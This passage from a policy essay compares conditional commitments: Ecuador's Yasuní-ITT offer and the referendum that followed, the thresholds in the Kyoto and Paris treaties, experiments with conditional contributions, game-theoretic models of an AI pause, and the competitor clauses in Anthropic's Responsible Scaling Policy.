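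The government held three of the six votes on the fund's steering committee, including that of the chair, who had a casting vote. A 2009 draft had made UNDP co-chair, as *La Iniciativa Yasuní-ITT* (Ospina Peralta 2010) shows by comparing the two versions. Between the two, Correa publicly rejected outside control over the spending as an infringement of Ecuador's sovereignty. The committee governed only the money, and the government alone would decide whether to drill.

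### Pledges and deposits

Reports of how much the offer had raised differed widely, mainly because some counted promises as money raised. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and all but the last come from UNDP's accounts and fact sheet.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Required by the end of 2011 | 100 |
| Received by the end of 2011 | 2.6 |
| "Mobilized" by August 2012, according to Ecuador's negotiators | 117 |
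| of which: deposited in the fund | 5.45 |
| of which: firm commitments not yet paid | 61.05 |
| of which: technical cooperation outside the fund | 50.75 |
| Received by the end of 2012 | 6.5 |
| Collected by the UN fund and a separate national fund, August 2013 | 13.3 |

In November 2012 several news outlets ran headlines saying that the project had raised 300 million dollars, but by the end of the year the UN fund had received about 2 per cent of that. Some of the pledges were genuine. Italy, for example, had signed a debt swap worth about 44 million dollars, to be paid in instalments, the first of which had arrived. In a debt swap, though, a creditor usually forgives a loan on condition that the debtor spends the money on an agreed purpose, so much of Italy's contribution would have come out of Ecuador's own budget.

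The 2011 deadline passed with less than 3 per cent of the required money in the fund, but UNDP's accounts show no refunds to donors in 2011 or 2012. By the negotiators' broader count, Ecuador had passed the 100 million mark by August 2012. The government could therefore treat the offer as still open in 2012 and as a failure a year later, and no outside body could overrule it either time.

Correa cancelled the offer in August 2013. He said contributions had reached 0.37 per cent of the sum Ecuador had asked for, according to *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (Ecuador Times, 2013). By then the fundraising team had spent 7.3 million dollars, more than half of what it had raised.

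### Why donors stayed away

One explanation is that donors did not trust a future government to keep the deal, and the weak repayment terms gave them good reason not to. In the 2012 figures, donors had put more than nine times as much into technical cooperation outside the fund as into the fund itself, which suggests that some were willing to help Ecuador but not through a committee its government controlled. This is weak evidence, because donors usually give aid through their own agencies.

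Donors also worried about setting a precedent. Germany had looked like a promising donor until its development minister, Dirk Niebel, declined in 2010 to pay into the fund, partly because other countries might then demand payment for leaving their own resources alone. Supporters of the offer wanted other countries to make similar demands, and Mongabay argued that the offer would make a real difference to the climate only if countries such as Peru, Bolivia and Nigeria copied it. But each imitator would mean another bill for donors' finance ministries, and some bills would come from governments that had never seriously intended to drill.

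The third explanation is Ecuador's own drilling plans. While asking for money to protect the ITT fields, the government was discussing drilling in Block 31 next door and planned to offer at least ten new oil concessions elsewhere in the Amazon in 2011. On the day of the signing, Amazon Watch's *Ecuador Signs Historic Yasuni-ITT Deal with UNDP* (2010) reported that indigenous groups were worried about new drilling in the southern rainforest. Any oil from those areas would have cancelled part of the climate benefit donors were paying for.

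These plans did not prove bad faith. Ecuador depended on oil revenue and had never offered to stop drilling everywhere. It also had to convince donors that it would drill in Yasuní if they didn't pay, because otherwise they had no reason to. But any sign that Ecuador was ready to drill also suggested that it wanted to, which made its promise never to drill there harder to believe.

The evidence doesn't settle how much each explanation mattered. Even with a perfectly designed fund, each rich country would have been tempted to let the others pay. Still, donors held back only by that temptation could have made small, refundable contributions at little risk, and few did.

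### A stop without conditions

In August 2023, Ecuadorians voted on whether the government should keep the oil in the ITT block in the ground indefinitely. The block then had 12 platforms and 230 wells producing about 57,000 barrels a day, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador referendum halts oil extraction in Yasuni National Park* (2023). About 59 per cent voted yes, with no payment required from abroad.

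The Constitutional Court had already decided that a yes vote would require the government to withdraw from the block within a year of the official result and bar it from signing new contracts to keep extracting there. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian Rights Group Files Case to Enforce Amazon Oil Referendum* (2025) gives 31 August 2024 as the deadline for shutting every well.

Three months before the vote, the state oil company Petroecuador asked the court to clarify the deadline because the company's studies showed that closure would take three years, but the court refused, according to Primicias' *Petroecuador necesitaría tres años para cerrar el ITT*. Daniel Noboa backed the closure while running for president in 2023. Once in office, he called a moratorium on the closure "feasible" because the government needed money for its war on criminal gangs, according to BNamericas' *Ecuador's president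 could postpone decision to close ITT oil block*. He created a committee to carry out the closure in May 2024, less than four months before the deadline.

The government closed the first well on 28 August 2024, three days before the deadline. By then it had given the court a plan that ran to December 2029, according to Primicias' *El 30 de agosto está previsto que inicie el cierre*. A year later it had closed 10 of 247 wells, CuencaHighLife's *Two years after voters ordered an end to Yasuní oil production* (2025) reported. Juan Bay, president of the Waorani Nation, whose ancestral land overlaps the park, gave the same figure in May 2026, citing a government report, in Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026). The government's plan now runs to 2034, according to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026).

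Estimates of the cost of closing the oil field properly range from about 500 million to 1.8 billion dollars, and a year may never have been enough to remove everything. But in Primicias' *Gobierno cerró el primer pozo del campo ITT este 28 de agosto*, Pedro Bermeo, a lawyer for Yasunidos, the citizens' group behind the referendum, argues that the government had to stop extracting by the deadline and could then remove the equipment gradually. The government tends to treat these as a single duty.

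An accident in September 2026 supports his point. *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block* (Silva, 2026) reports that a blown fuse set off emergency shutdowns at 161 of the block's wells and reduced output by about 25,000 barrels. An emergency shutdown is not the same as sealing a well, but it shows that the flow of oil can be stopped before 2034.

The income from the block is a more likely reason for the delay. An earlier government put the block's benefits to the country at about 1.2 billion dollars a year, according to Primicias' *Ecuador hizo en 2023 una inédita consulta contra la extracción*. At that rate, the block earned as much in four days as Correa's offer had raised in three years.

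### The offer and the order compared

| | Offer, 2007–2013 | Referendum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 3.6 billion dollars from abroad | None |
| Judge | Government | Constitutional Court |
| First deadline | 100 million dollars by the end of 2011 | All wells shut by 31 August 2024 |
| Cost of backing out | Repaying certificates, at most about 13 million dollars | Lawsuits and protests, but no penalty so far |
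| Result | Cancelled, with extraction from 2016 | 10 of 247 wells closed by May 2026 |

The referendum was much clearer than Correa's offer, which he could end without breaking a promise by announcing that the world had not paid enough. Noboa's government has missed a court deadline and cannot blame anyone abroad. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to halt oil operations in Yasuní to protect the isolated peoples. That November, Yasunidos asked the Constitutional Court to enforce the vote and dismiss the officials who had ignored it.

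Despite this clarity, Ecuador has closed few wells so far. The Constitutional Court is still monitoring compliance, but it depends on the government to carry out its orders, and the Noboa administration has called the court "the enemy of the people". The only people known to have paid a fine are two members of Yasunidos, who were charged about $18,000 between them over a discrepancy in the campaign's financial reports that the group puts at 39 cents.

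The effects of the offer and the referendum on oil production are harder to compare. Nobody extracted oil from the ITT fields while the offer was open, so the offer may have delayed extraction by several years. But production did not start until three years after the cancellation, so the fields might have stayed untouched for much of the offer period anyway. The referendum came too late to prevent extraction. It may have discouraged new investment in the block, though a member of Ecuador's National Assembly told Mongabay of reports that the government wanted to expand drilling in the area.

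### How waiting made it harder to stop

Ecuador had less to lose by giving up the oil in 2007 than in 2023, even apart from changes in the oil price. Suppose a field will yield oil worth 10 billion dollars, and costs 3 billion to build and 2 billion to run. A government that abandons it before construction gives up a profit of 5 billion. After construction it gives up 8 billion, because the 3 billion is already spent. Petroecuador had put about 2 billion dollars into the ITT block by 2023. Closing a field early also means paying to dismantle it sooner, and by then workers and the national budget depend on the income.

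Preparing to go ahead while offering to stop therefore makes the threat believable, but it also raises the price at which the pledger would be willing to stop, even when the offer is sincere. Correa's offer did not allow for this. The price stayed at 3.6 billion dollars while oil became more valuable, and the certificates did not become more expensive to break.

AI developers that offer to pause while building data centres and signing up customers are in a similar position, since a pause would not recover what they have already spent. But a technical lead loses value faster than oil in the ground. Ecuador could wait six years for donors and still have all its oil to sell.

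## Commitments that take effect automatically once enough others join

President Correa decided for himself that the world had not paid Ecuador enough. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 also depended on what other countries did, but each set a numerical threshold for taking effect, and the United Nations kept the count. Both reached their thresholds and took effect without any further decision by the governments that had already joined.

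### The thresholds in the two climate treaties

A government ratifies a treaty by depositing a document that states its consent to be bound. Under the Kyoto Protocol, that consent took effect only 90 days after at least 55 governments had ratified, including developed countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Each early ratification was therefore a conditional pledge to accept the treaty's obligations if enough others joined.

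The European Union, Japan and Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. President George W. Bush had withdrawn American support the year before, so the Protocol could not reach the required 55 per cent of the group's emissions without Russia, which had 17 per cent, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* (2004). Russia ratified in November 2004, and the Protocol took effect for 128 parties in February 2005. In a declaration that the United Nations publishes with the list of parties, Russia noted that the Protocol could enter into force "only if the Russian Federation ratifies it". A threshold like this gives bargaining power to any country whose share of emissions the others cannot replace.

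The Paris Agreement had a similar rule, but it counted global emissions of all greenhouse gases. The dates come from the United Nations' official notice, *Paris Agreement* (2016), and the totals from Bioenergy International.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governments needed | 55 | 55 |
| Emissions they had to cover | 55% of developed countries' CO2 in 1990 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions |
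| Threshold reached | November 2004, with Russia | 5 October 2016, with 74 parties and 58.82% |
| Took effect | 16 February 2005 | 4 November 2016 |
| Time since adoption | Just over seven years | Under eleven months |

For both treaties, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty documents as depositary, counted the ratifications and told governments the start date, so nobody had to interpret a word like "comparable" first. A government that had ratified Kyoto in 2002 and regretted it by 2004 had no vote on whether the threshold had been met. By contrast, the EU's 30 per cent offer needed a report and a new vote, and Australian ministers could set aside the Climate Change Authority's findings.

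Checking whether the threshold had been met was easy because the Secretary-General needed to know only which governments had ratified and what share of emissions they produced, not whether any had cut emissions. Governments had also done the hard bargaining over their Kyoto targets before the protocol took effect. The Paris Agreement probably took effect faster in part because it required less. Once it reached its threshold, governments had to submit plans and report on them, but they did not have to meet their targets.

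### Canada's exit and everyone else's compliance

Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the end of the period its target covered.

The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that unless Canada withdrew, it would have to transfer 14 billion dollars to other countries because it was so far above its target. Maclean's printed his full statement in *Canada out of Kyoto*, in which he also complained that the Protocol did not cover the United States or China. Canada knew this when it ratified, because Bush had already withdrawn American support and the Protocol had never set a target for China. Canada had accepted a threshold of 55 per cent of developed countries' emissions in 2002, and Kent was in effect replacing it with a stricter condition nine years later. He also correctly called withdrawal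 a legal right. A numerical trigger determines when an obligation begins, but it can't prevent a country from leaving once the obligation becomes expensive.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, examined the final figures for 2008 to 2012 and found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. The United States and Canada also had targets but did not take part fully. Nine of the 36, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than they had promised and made up the difference with emission units bought abroad.

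This record is less impressive than it looks. The 36 countries together beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but Shishlov and colleagues put "hot air" at 2.2 billion tonnes. Hot air is the surplus that former communist countries held because their industries collapsed after 1990, the year from which Kyoto measured cuts. American and Canadian participation would have reduced the margin by about another billion tonnes. The perfect score also partly reflects selection, since Canada faced a 14-billion-dollar bill and left before it had to pay. Climate policies did contribute, but the study did not measure how much.

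### Letting each country write its own schedule

Kyoto gave each government a choice between joining with a fixed target and staying out. The scheme that Heitzig and colleagues designed, in which countries pass matching laws, is more flexible. Each country publishes a schedule of the least it will do for every level of action by the others. The designers call this a conditional commitment function, and write it as

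aᵢ = cᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

where aᵢ is country i's minimum action and a₋ᵢ is the list of what all the others do. The schedule may rise or stay flat as the others do more, but it may not fall. A formula then finds the largest set of actions a* in which nobody has to do more than its own schedule promises:

aᵢ* ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ*) for every country i

Several sets of actions often pass this test, including the one in which nobody does anything. The formula selects the largest set. For example, if two countries each promise to cut emissions by 20 per cent unconditionally, and by 30 per cent if the other does the same, the formula commits both to 30 per cent.

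One can find the largest set by starting from each party's maximum offer and lowering any whose condition isn't met. In the designers' example, A promises half of the world total, up to 10 gigatonnes of carbon a year, and B, C and D promise 8 each if the total reaches 30. The maximum offers add up to 34, which is above 30, and half of 34 is more than A's maximum. No offer needs lowering, so A commits to 10 and the others to 8 each. The figures are illustrative, since 34 gigatonnes of carbon is about twice the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions.

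Heitzig and colleagues do not work out what happens if D drops out, but the same method gives the answer:

1. The top offers now add up to 10 + 8 + 8 = 26.
2. That is less than 30, so B and C owe nothing.
3. Only A's 10 remains. A promised half of the total, and half of 10 is 5. But if A cuts 5, then 5 is the total, and it owes 2.5, and so on down to zero.

D withdrew 8 gigatonnes and the world lost 34. Kyoto was sturdier in this respect, because Canada's departure did not release anybody else.

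B and C could limit the damage by adding a lower step to their schedules, such as 4 gigatonnes each if the total reaches 12. If D then left, B and C would owe 4 each and A would owe 8, half of a total of 16. Similarly, the designers favour smooth schedules because if a recession forces one country to lower its offer, the others' obligations shrink a little instead of vanishing.

However, a parliament can rewrite its schedule when costs rise, so the promise binds only until the next vote. Even though the simulations assumed full compliance, the learning algorithms captured only about half of the possible gain from cooperating in a simple two-country game, and the results in a larger climate model were mixed. The team suspects the algorithms were at fault. It also suggests that citizens could sue to make a government honour its law, as Urgenda did over the Dutch target.

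### Conditional offers in the laboratory

Human players did better with a simpler version. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, let players say they would contribute to a common project if at least a certain number of people did. Players contributed significantly more than when they could only choose whether to give. The details come from Reischmann (2015), *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, a working paper that appears to describe the same experiment.

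The 195 participants, mostly students in Heidelberg, played in fixed groups of five for twenty rounds. Each round they received 10 points to keep or put into the project. Each contribution gave every member of the group 6 points, so each member earned 30 points if all five contributed and 10 if none did. But a player who contributed gave up 10 points and got only 6 back from their own contribution.

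In the conditional version, each player named how many of the others had to contribute before they would, and a computer chose the largest group whose conditions all held. This changes what a player can gain by holding out. If all five players require the other four to contribute, anyone who drops out brings the whole group down from 30 points to 10.

The table gives average contribution rates in the last ten rounds. In the second row, each player had a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing from the project, and the figures cover only players who did gain.

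| | Simple giving | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains, and everyone knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Players are unsure who gains | 53% | 81% |

The difference grew over time because contributions under simple giving started fairly high and then declined, as they usually do in such games, while the conditional groups held steady or improved. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, later let players offer amounts instead of a plain yes or no. When players had full information, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no one could have earned more without someone else earning less.

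Conditional commitments had two weaknesses. When players were unsure who gained, cooperation collapsed in the final rounds, because some people tried to withdraw and a single exit could end a group's cooperation. A player could also free ride indefinitely. If four players each commit to contribute as long as three others do, the fifth can keep 10 points and collect another 24 from their contributions, while each of them earns only 24.

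The computer also carried out every promise, which no government or company can count on. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* found that a credible promise from the leader helped only if the leader did not take an outsized share of the gains. The basic Heidelberg game met both requirements because the computer enforced the offers and everyone gained equally from the project. Its high contribution rates therefore show what conditional offers can achieve when participants can trust that promises will be kept.

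### Two developers deciding whether to pause

No developer paused after the 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

An invented example shows how much more confidence a pause requires than a cut in emissions. Suppose that when one of two parties acts, by cutting or pausing, it loses 3 and both parties gain 2. In a race, a party that acts alone also gives its rival a lead, which adds 4 to the rival's payoff and takes 4 from its own. The payoffs to one party are as follows.

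| | Shared-benefit problem | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 1 | 1 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 |
| It acts alone | −1 | −5 |
| Only the other acts | 2 | 6 |

In both columns, each party does better by not acting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer acting together to neither acting. A rule that binds them only once both have joined, and that neither can break, solves the two problems equally well because neither party ever acts alone.

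The difference appears when the other party might cheat. Let p be the chance that it keeps its word. Joining is better than staying out, which is worth 0, if

- shared-benefit problem: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) > 0, so p must be above 50 per cent
- race: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) > 0, so p must be above 83 per cent

A promise that is strong enough for a climate agreement may therefore be too weak for an AI pause, even when the agreement and the pause would bring the same benefit.

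How much confidence a developer needs depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries with illustrative numbers. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at a further 4. Active development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause and share control equally, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. By the same method, each gets 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the country that pauses gets 0.6.

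On these numbers, a country would need only about 21 per cent confidence in its rival to prefer joining. Pausing alone is barely worse than racing, because a race between two countries is so likely to end in disaster. But each country could still gain by cheating (3.2 against 2.5), so without monitoring both would advance. Even with monitoring, Gan finds that a race remains a stable outcome, since a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Gan also concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control.

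Someone who thinks the danger is small may not want even a mutual pause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both are careful. Both do better overall by being careful only if the chance that unsafe play ends in ruin exceeds about 13 per cent. Two developers with those payoffs who put the risk at 5 per cent would have no reason to offer each other a pause, even if they could enforce it perfectly.

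A conditional promise is most useful where a party wants to pause if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give formulas for when states are in that position. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, which would be a catastrophe for everyone. The key variable is the cost of that catastrophe, on a scale where 1 means it would be as bad as winning safely would be good. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

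- If the cost is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

A conditional promise to pause makes sense only in the middle of this scale, since it would be insincere at the bottom and the condition would be unnecessary at the top. The middle range is wide, covering anyone who thinks that losing control would be two to eight times as bad as winning would be good. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing towards superintelligence are in such a "trust dilemma", because the race itself threatens their survival. If so, a believable promise would solve much of the problem, because neither side would want to cheat while the other was keeping its word.

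The formulas are less encouraging when one state is well ahead, because the leader may prefer to pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake it. The follower's promise to pause would then have little credibility. In the model, a pause is also perfectly safe and states choose only once, whereas real developers would face the choice again every few months.

An AI pause would need broader participation than Kyoto did. Kyoto could take effect with 55 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions covered, because members' cuts still helped the climate while the United States stayed out. If developers with 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power paused, the others could take the lead. A pause would therefore need to include nearly every frontier developer, which would give each of them the leverage Russia had in 2004, when Kyoto could not take effect without it.

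Developers could also agree on a trigger other than the number of participants. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. The auditor would decide whether the condition had been met, and the condition would depend directly on how dangerous the models are. But each developer's progress would depend on its competitors' test results, and each would still need to know that the others had paused.

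### A pledge for researchers instead of companies

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post published in May 2026, proposes a pledge for individual employees rather than companies. Signatories would promise to stop work on improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer sign the same statement. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The post tentatively lists the developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

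The author proposed starting with a survey asking whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge. A website would then show the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies, so that people could see how close the pledge was to taking effect. One model for the idea was a moratorium in synthetic biology, where scientists stopped their own work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The author could not run the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on.

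The design has much in common with the Kyoto threshold, including a condition that anyone can check by counting. But N is hard to choose. If N is 50, the trigger might be within reach, but the stoppage would hardly affect a company with thousands of employees. If N is large enough to slow a company down, the condition becomes very hard to meet, because all seven companies have to reach it. If each company independently had a 70 per cent chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only about 8 per cent of the time. The chances would not be fully independent, since a rising count at one company might encourage people at another, and the website is partly meant to have that effect. But a single company where few employees are worried, or where they are afraid to join, could still block the whole pledge.

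Employees would have reason to be frightened, because they could lose their jobs. In the United States, a foreign worker on a common type of visa then has 60 days to find a new employer. The post cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the country studied elsewhere, though some of them now have permanent residence or citizenship. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but American researchers might then refuse to sign, for the same reason Kent gave for leaving Kyoto.

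The organisers would also have to confirm that signatories worked where they said they did. The author has no risk-free way to check a work email address, and an employer that found the list could identify everyone on it. People would also be able to revoke their pledges if their jobs or circumstances changed. That is reasonable, but signatories who can see from a public count that the stoppage is close also know when to back out. The Heidelberg groups whose cooperation collapsed in the last rounds had far less at stake.

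Readers of the proposal raised two further objections. The first was that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still need their researchers but agreed that it may soon be too late for such an action. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a walkout would probably slow the company less than it would have a few years ago. The second objection was that a year-long stoppage would let the companies just behind the leaders overtake them unless those companies' researchers joined in. One reader estimated that the developers he or she trusted least were only two to five months behind.

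The author argues that the exercise would be worthwhile even if it never triggered a stoppage, because many signatures would show that the people building these systems were willing to make a sacrifice to slow down, while few would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself. The first claim is convincing, since a promise that puts someone's job at risk is stronger evidence of concern than an open letter. A low count would be harder to interpret, because researchers might not sign if they were not worried, feared for their visas, or expected too few people at some other company to sign.

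## Anthropic's pause commitment and the clauses about competitors

The researchers' pledge would need signatures at seven companies before it bound anyone. A single developer can instead write conditions about its rivals into its own rules, as Anthropic has done in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it handles catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if its own safeguards fell short. Since February 2026, its promises to delay development have depended on what competitors can do.

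### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

The original policy set levels of dangerous capability and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The pledge was close to unconditional, with one exception from October 2024, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger level without equivalent protection.

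Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to up to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have the tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below. It had sensible reasons for some of these changes. The three-month rule, for example, had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over good ones. Anthropic also added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But the changes left more to the company's judgement.

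On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contained the pause commitment.

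In the new policy, Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

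This is the race problem again, and the argument depends on the assumption that competitors would not copy a lone pause. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company's example has changed what its competitors do, because they want to copy the safety practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. Both can be true if competitors will copy a cheap safeguard but not an expensive halt. That seems likely, though nobody has tried a halt.

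Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that automates AI research, the policy recommends that developers show that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This would probably require security at around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and monitor all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports that outsiders review. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more.

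### What counts as a highly capable model

Two of the three commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, so a good deal depends on the definition. In February 2026 the term meant a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one. Readers pointed out that this might refer either to the pace of progress or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic chose the pace. It revised the test again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model is highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses a threshold with two alternative tests:

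- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double their earlier rate, automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods together used to make training nine times as effective each year, doubling that rate would make it 81 times as effective each year, since 9 × 9 = 81.

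The July revision excludes one case that the earlier wording might have covered. Suppose the usual ninefold improvement would have slowed to threefold because new ideas were running out, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold improvements. But progress would be no faster than in the past, so it would not meet the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating.

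That is a fair way to define the start of runaway self-improvement. But nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, so the test has the same weakness as Indonesia's emissions forecast. Anthropic also rewrote the trigger for its promises twice in under five months, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Three commitments that depend on competitors

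Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026. The commitments in the policy's Appendix A are the same as in version 3.0. The table uses short names for them.

| | Lead clause | Matching clause | Upleveling clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | All competitors that have, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost |
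| Evidence required | "Clear evidence" about competitors | "Strong evidence" | "Strong evidence" |
| Promise | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until able to | Make "a significant effort" to match or exceed that standard |
| Way out | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic judges that it has caught up, or a competitor no longer qualifies | Anthropic need not delay |

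The lead clause is the closest remaining provision to the 2023 promise. It requires Anthropic to pause when no competitor is close enough to overtake it, but pausing uses up that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make its model safe, the obligation would lapse before the work was finished, just as a second company was about to build an equally dangerous model.

This commitment is also harder to trigger than to leave. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but it may resume as soon as it stops believing that it has a significant lead. Even a rumour about a rival's unreleased model might be enough to undermine that belief.

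Under the matching clause, Anthropic would have to keep up with careful competitors, but it is unclear which of them sets the standard. The policy refers only to the "overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". If three companies have very different safeguards, this could mean matching the best, the weakest or something in between. Anthropic uses its own best efforts to assess that posture. The phrase "strong argument" is about as open to interpretation as "comparable" was in the EU's climate offer.

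The matching clause has one advantage over the climate pledges in which each country waited for the rest, because it can bring in the last company. Suppose four companies had highly capable models and had all adopted the clause. If three could show that their risks were contained, the fourth would have to delay until it matched them. But the clause cannot start the process, because if only two of the four were careful, neither of the others would have to stop, since each could point to the other.

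The upleveling clause covers all models, not just highly capable ones, so it could apply today. If a rival found a cheap way to catch twice as many attempts to misuse its models, Anthropic would have to try to match it, but could keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

### What Anthropic would owe if its competitors paused

None of these clauses commits Anthropic to pausing if others pause. The following table assumes that Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to build one.

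| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Clause that applies | Anthropic's obligation to delay |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Lead clause | Until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Several will, and all can show that risk is contained | Matching clause | Until its safeguards match theirs |
| Several will, and one cannot show this | Neither | None |
| It cannot tell | Neither is clearly triggered | Depends on its "best judgment" |
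| All have verifiably stopped before building one | Probably the lead clause | Until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |

In the last case, Anthropic's rivals would have paused, but Anthropic could continue once it had concluded that its own model was safe. Even if a pause counts as risk reduction, the matching clause does not seem to cover a company that has stopped short of a highly capable model, because that company will not "soon develop" one. Anthropic's June 2026 statement about pausing if others did therefore went further than its policy, though in weaker language.

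The third case matters most because it is the one Anthropic described when it rewrote the policy. Under the matching clause, a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from any duty to delay. Anthropic says in the appendix that it remains free to act anyway and "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the clauses do not cover. It added this statement in April 2026 and described it as a clarification, because version 3.0 had never prevented it from pausing.

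The fourth case may well be the most common. Anthropic admits in the appendix that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. A developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and its safeguards depend on internal practices that outsiders rarely see. Both clauses require firm evidence about these models and safeguards, and without it Anthropic has no duty to delay.

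### Who judges, and who can change the text

Most climate pledges did not name a judge, but Anthropic's policy gives that role to the company itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what that means for development and release. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Appendix A does not require the company to announce that it believes one of the scenarios applies.

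The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the Board of Directors approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change a commitment without advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

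The Trust has more power in some other decisions. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its models add little to a danger competitors have already created, both the Board and the Trust must approve the report that justifies this. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus.

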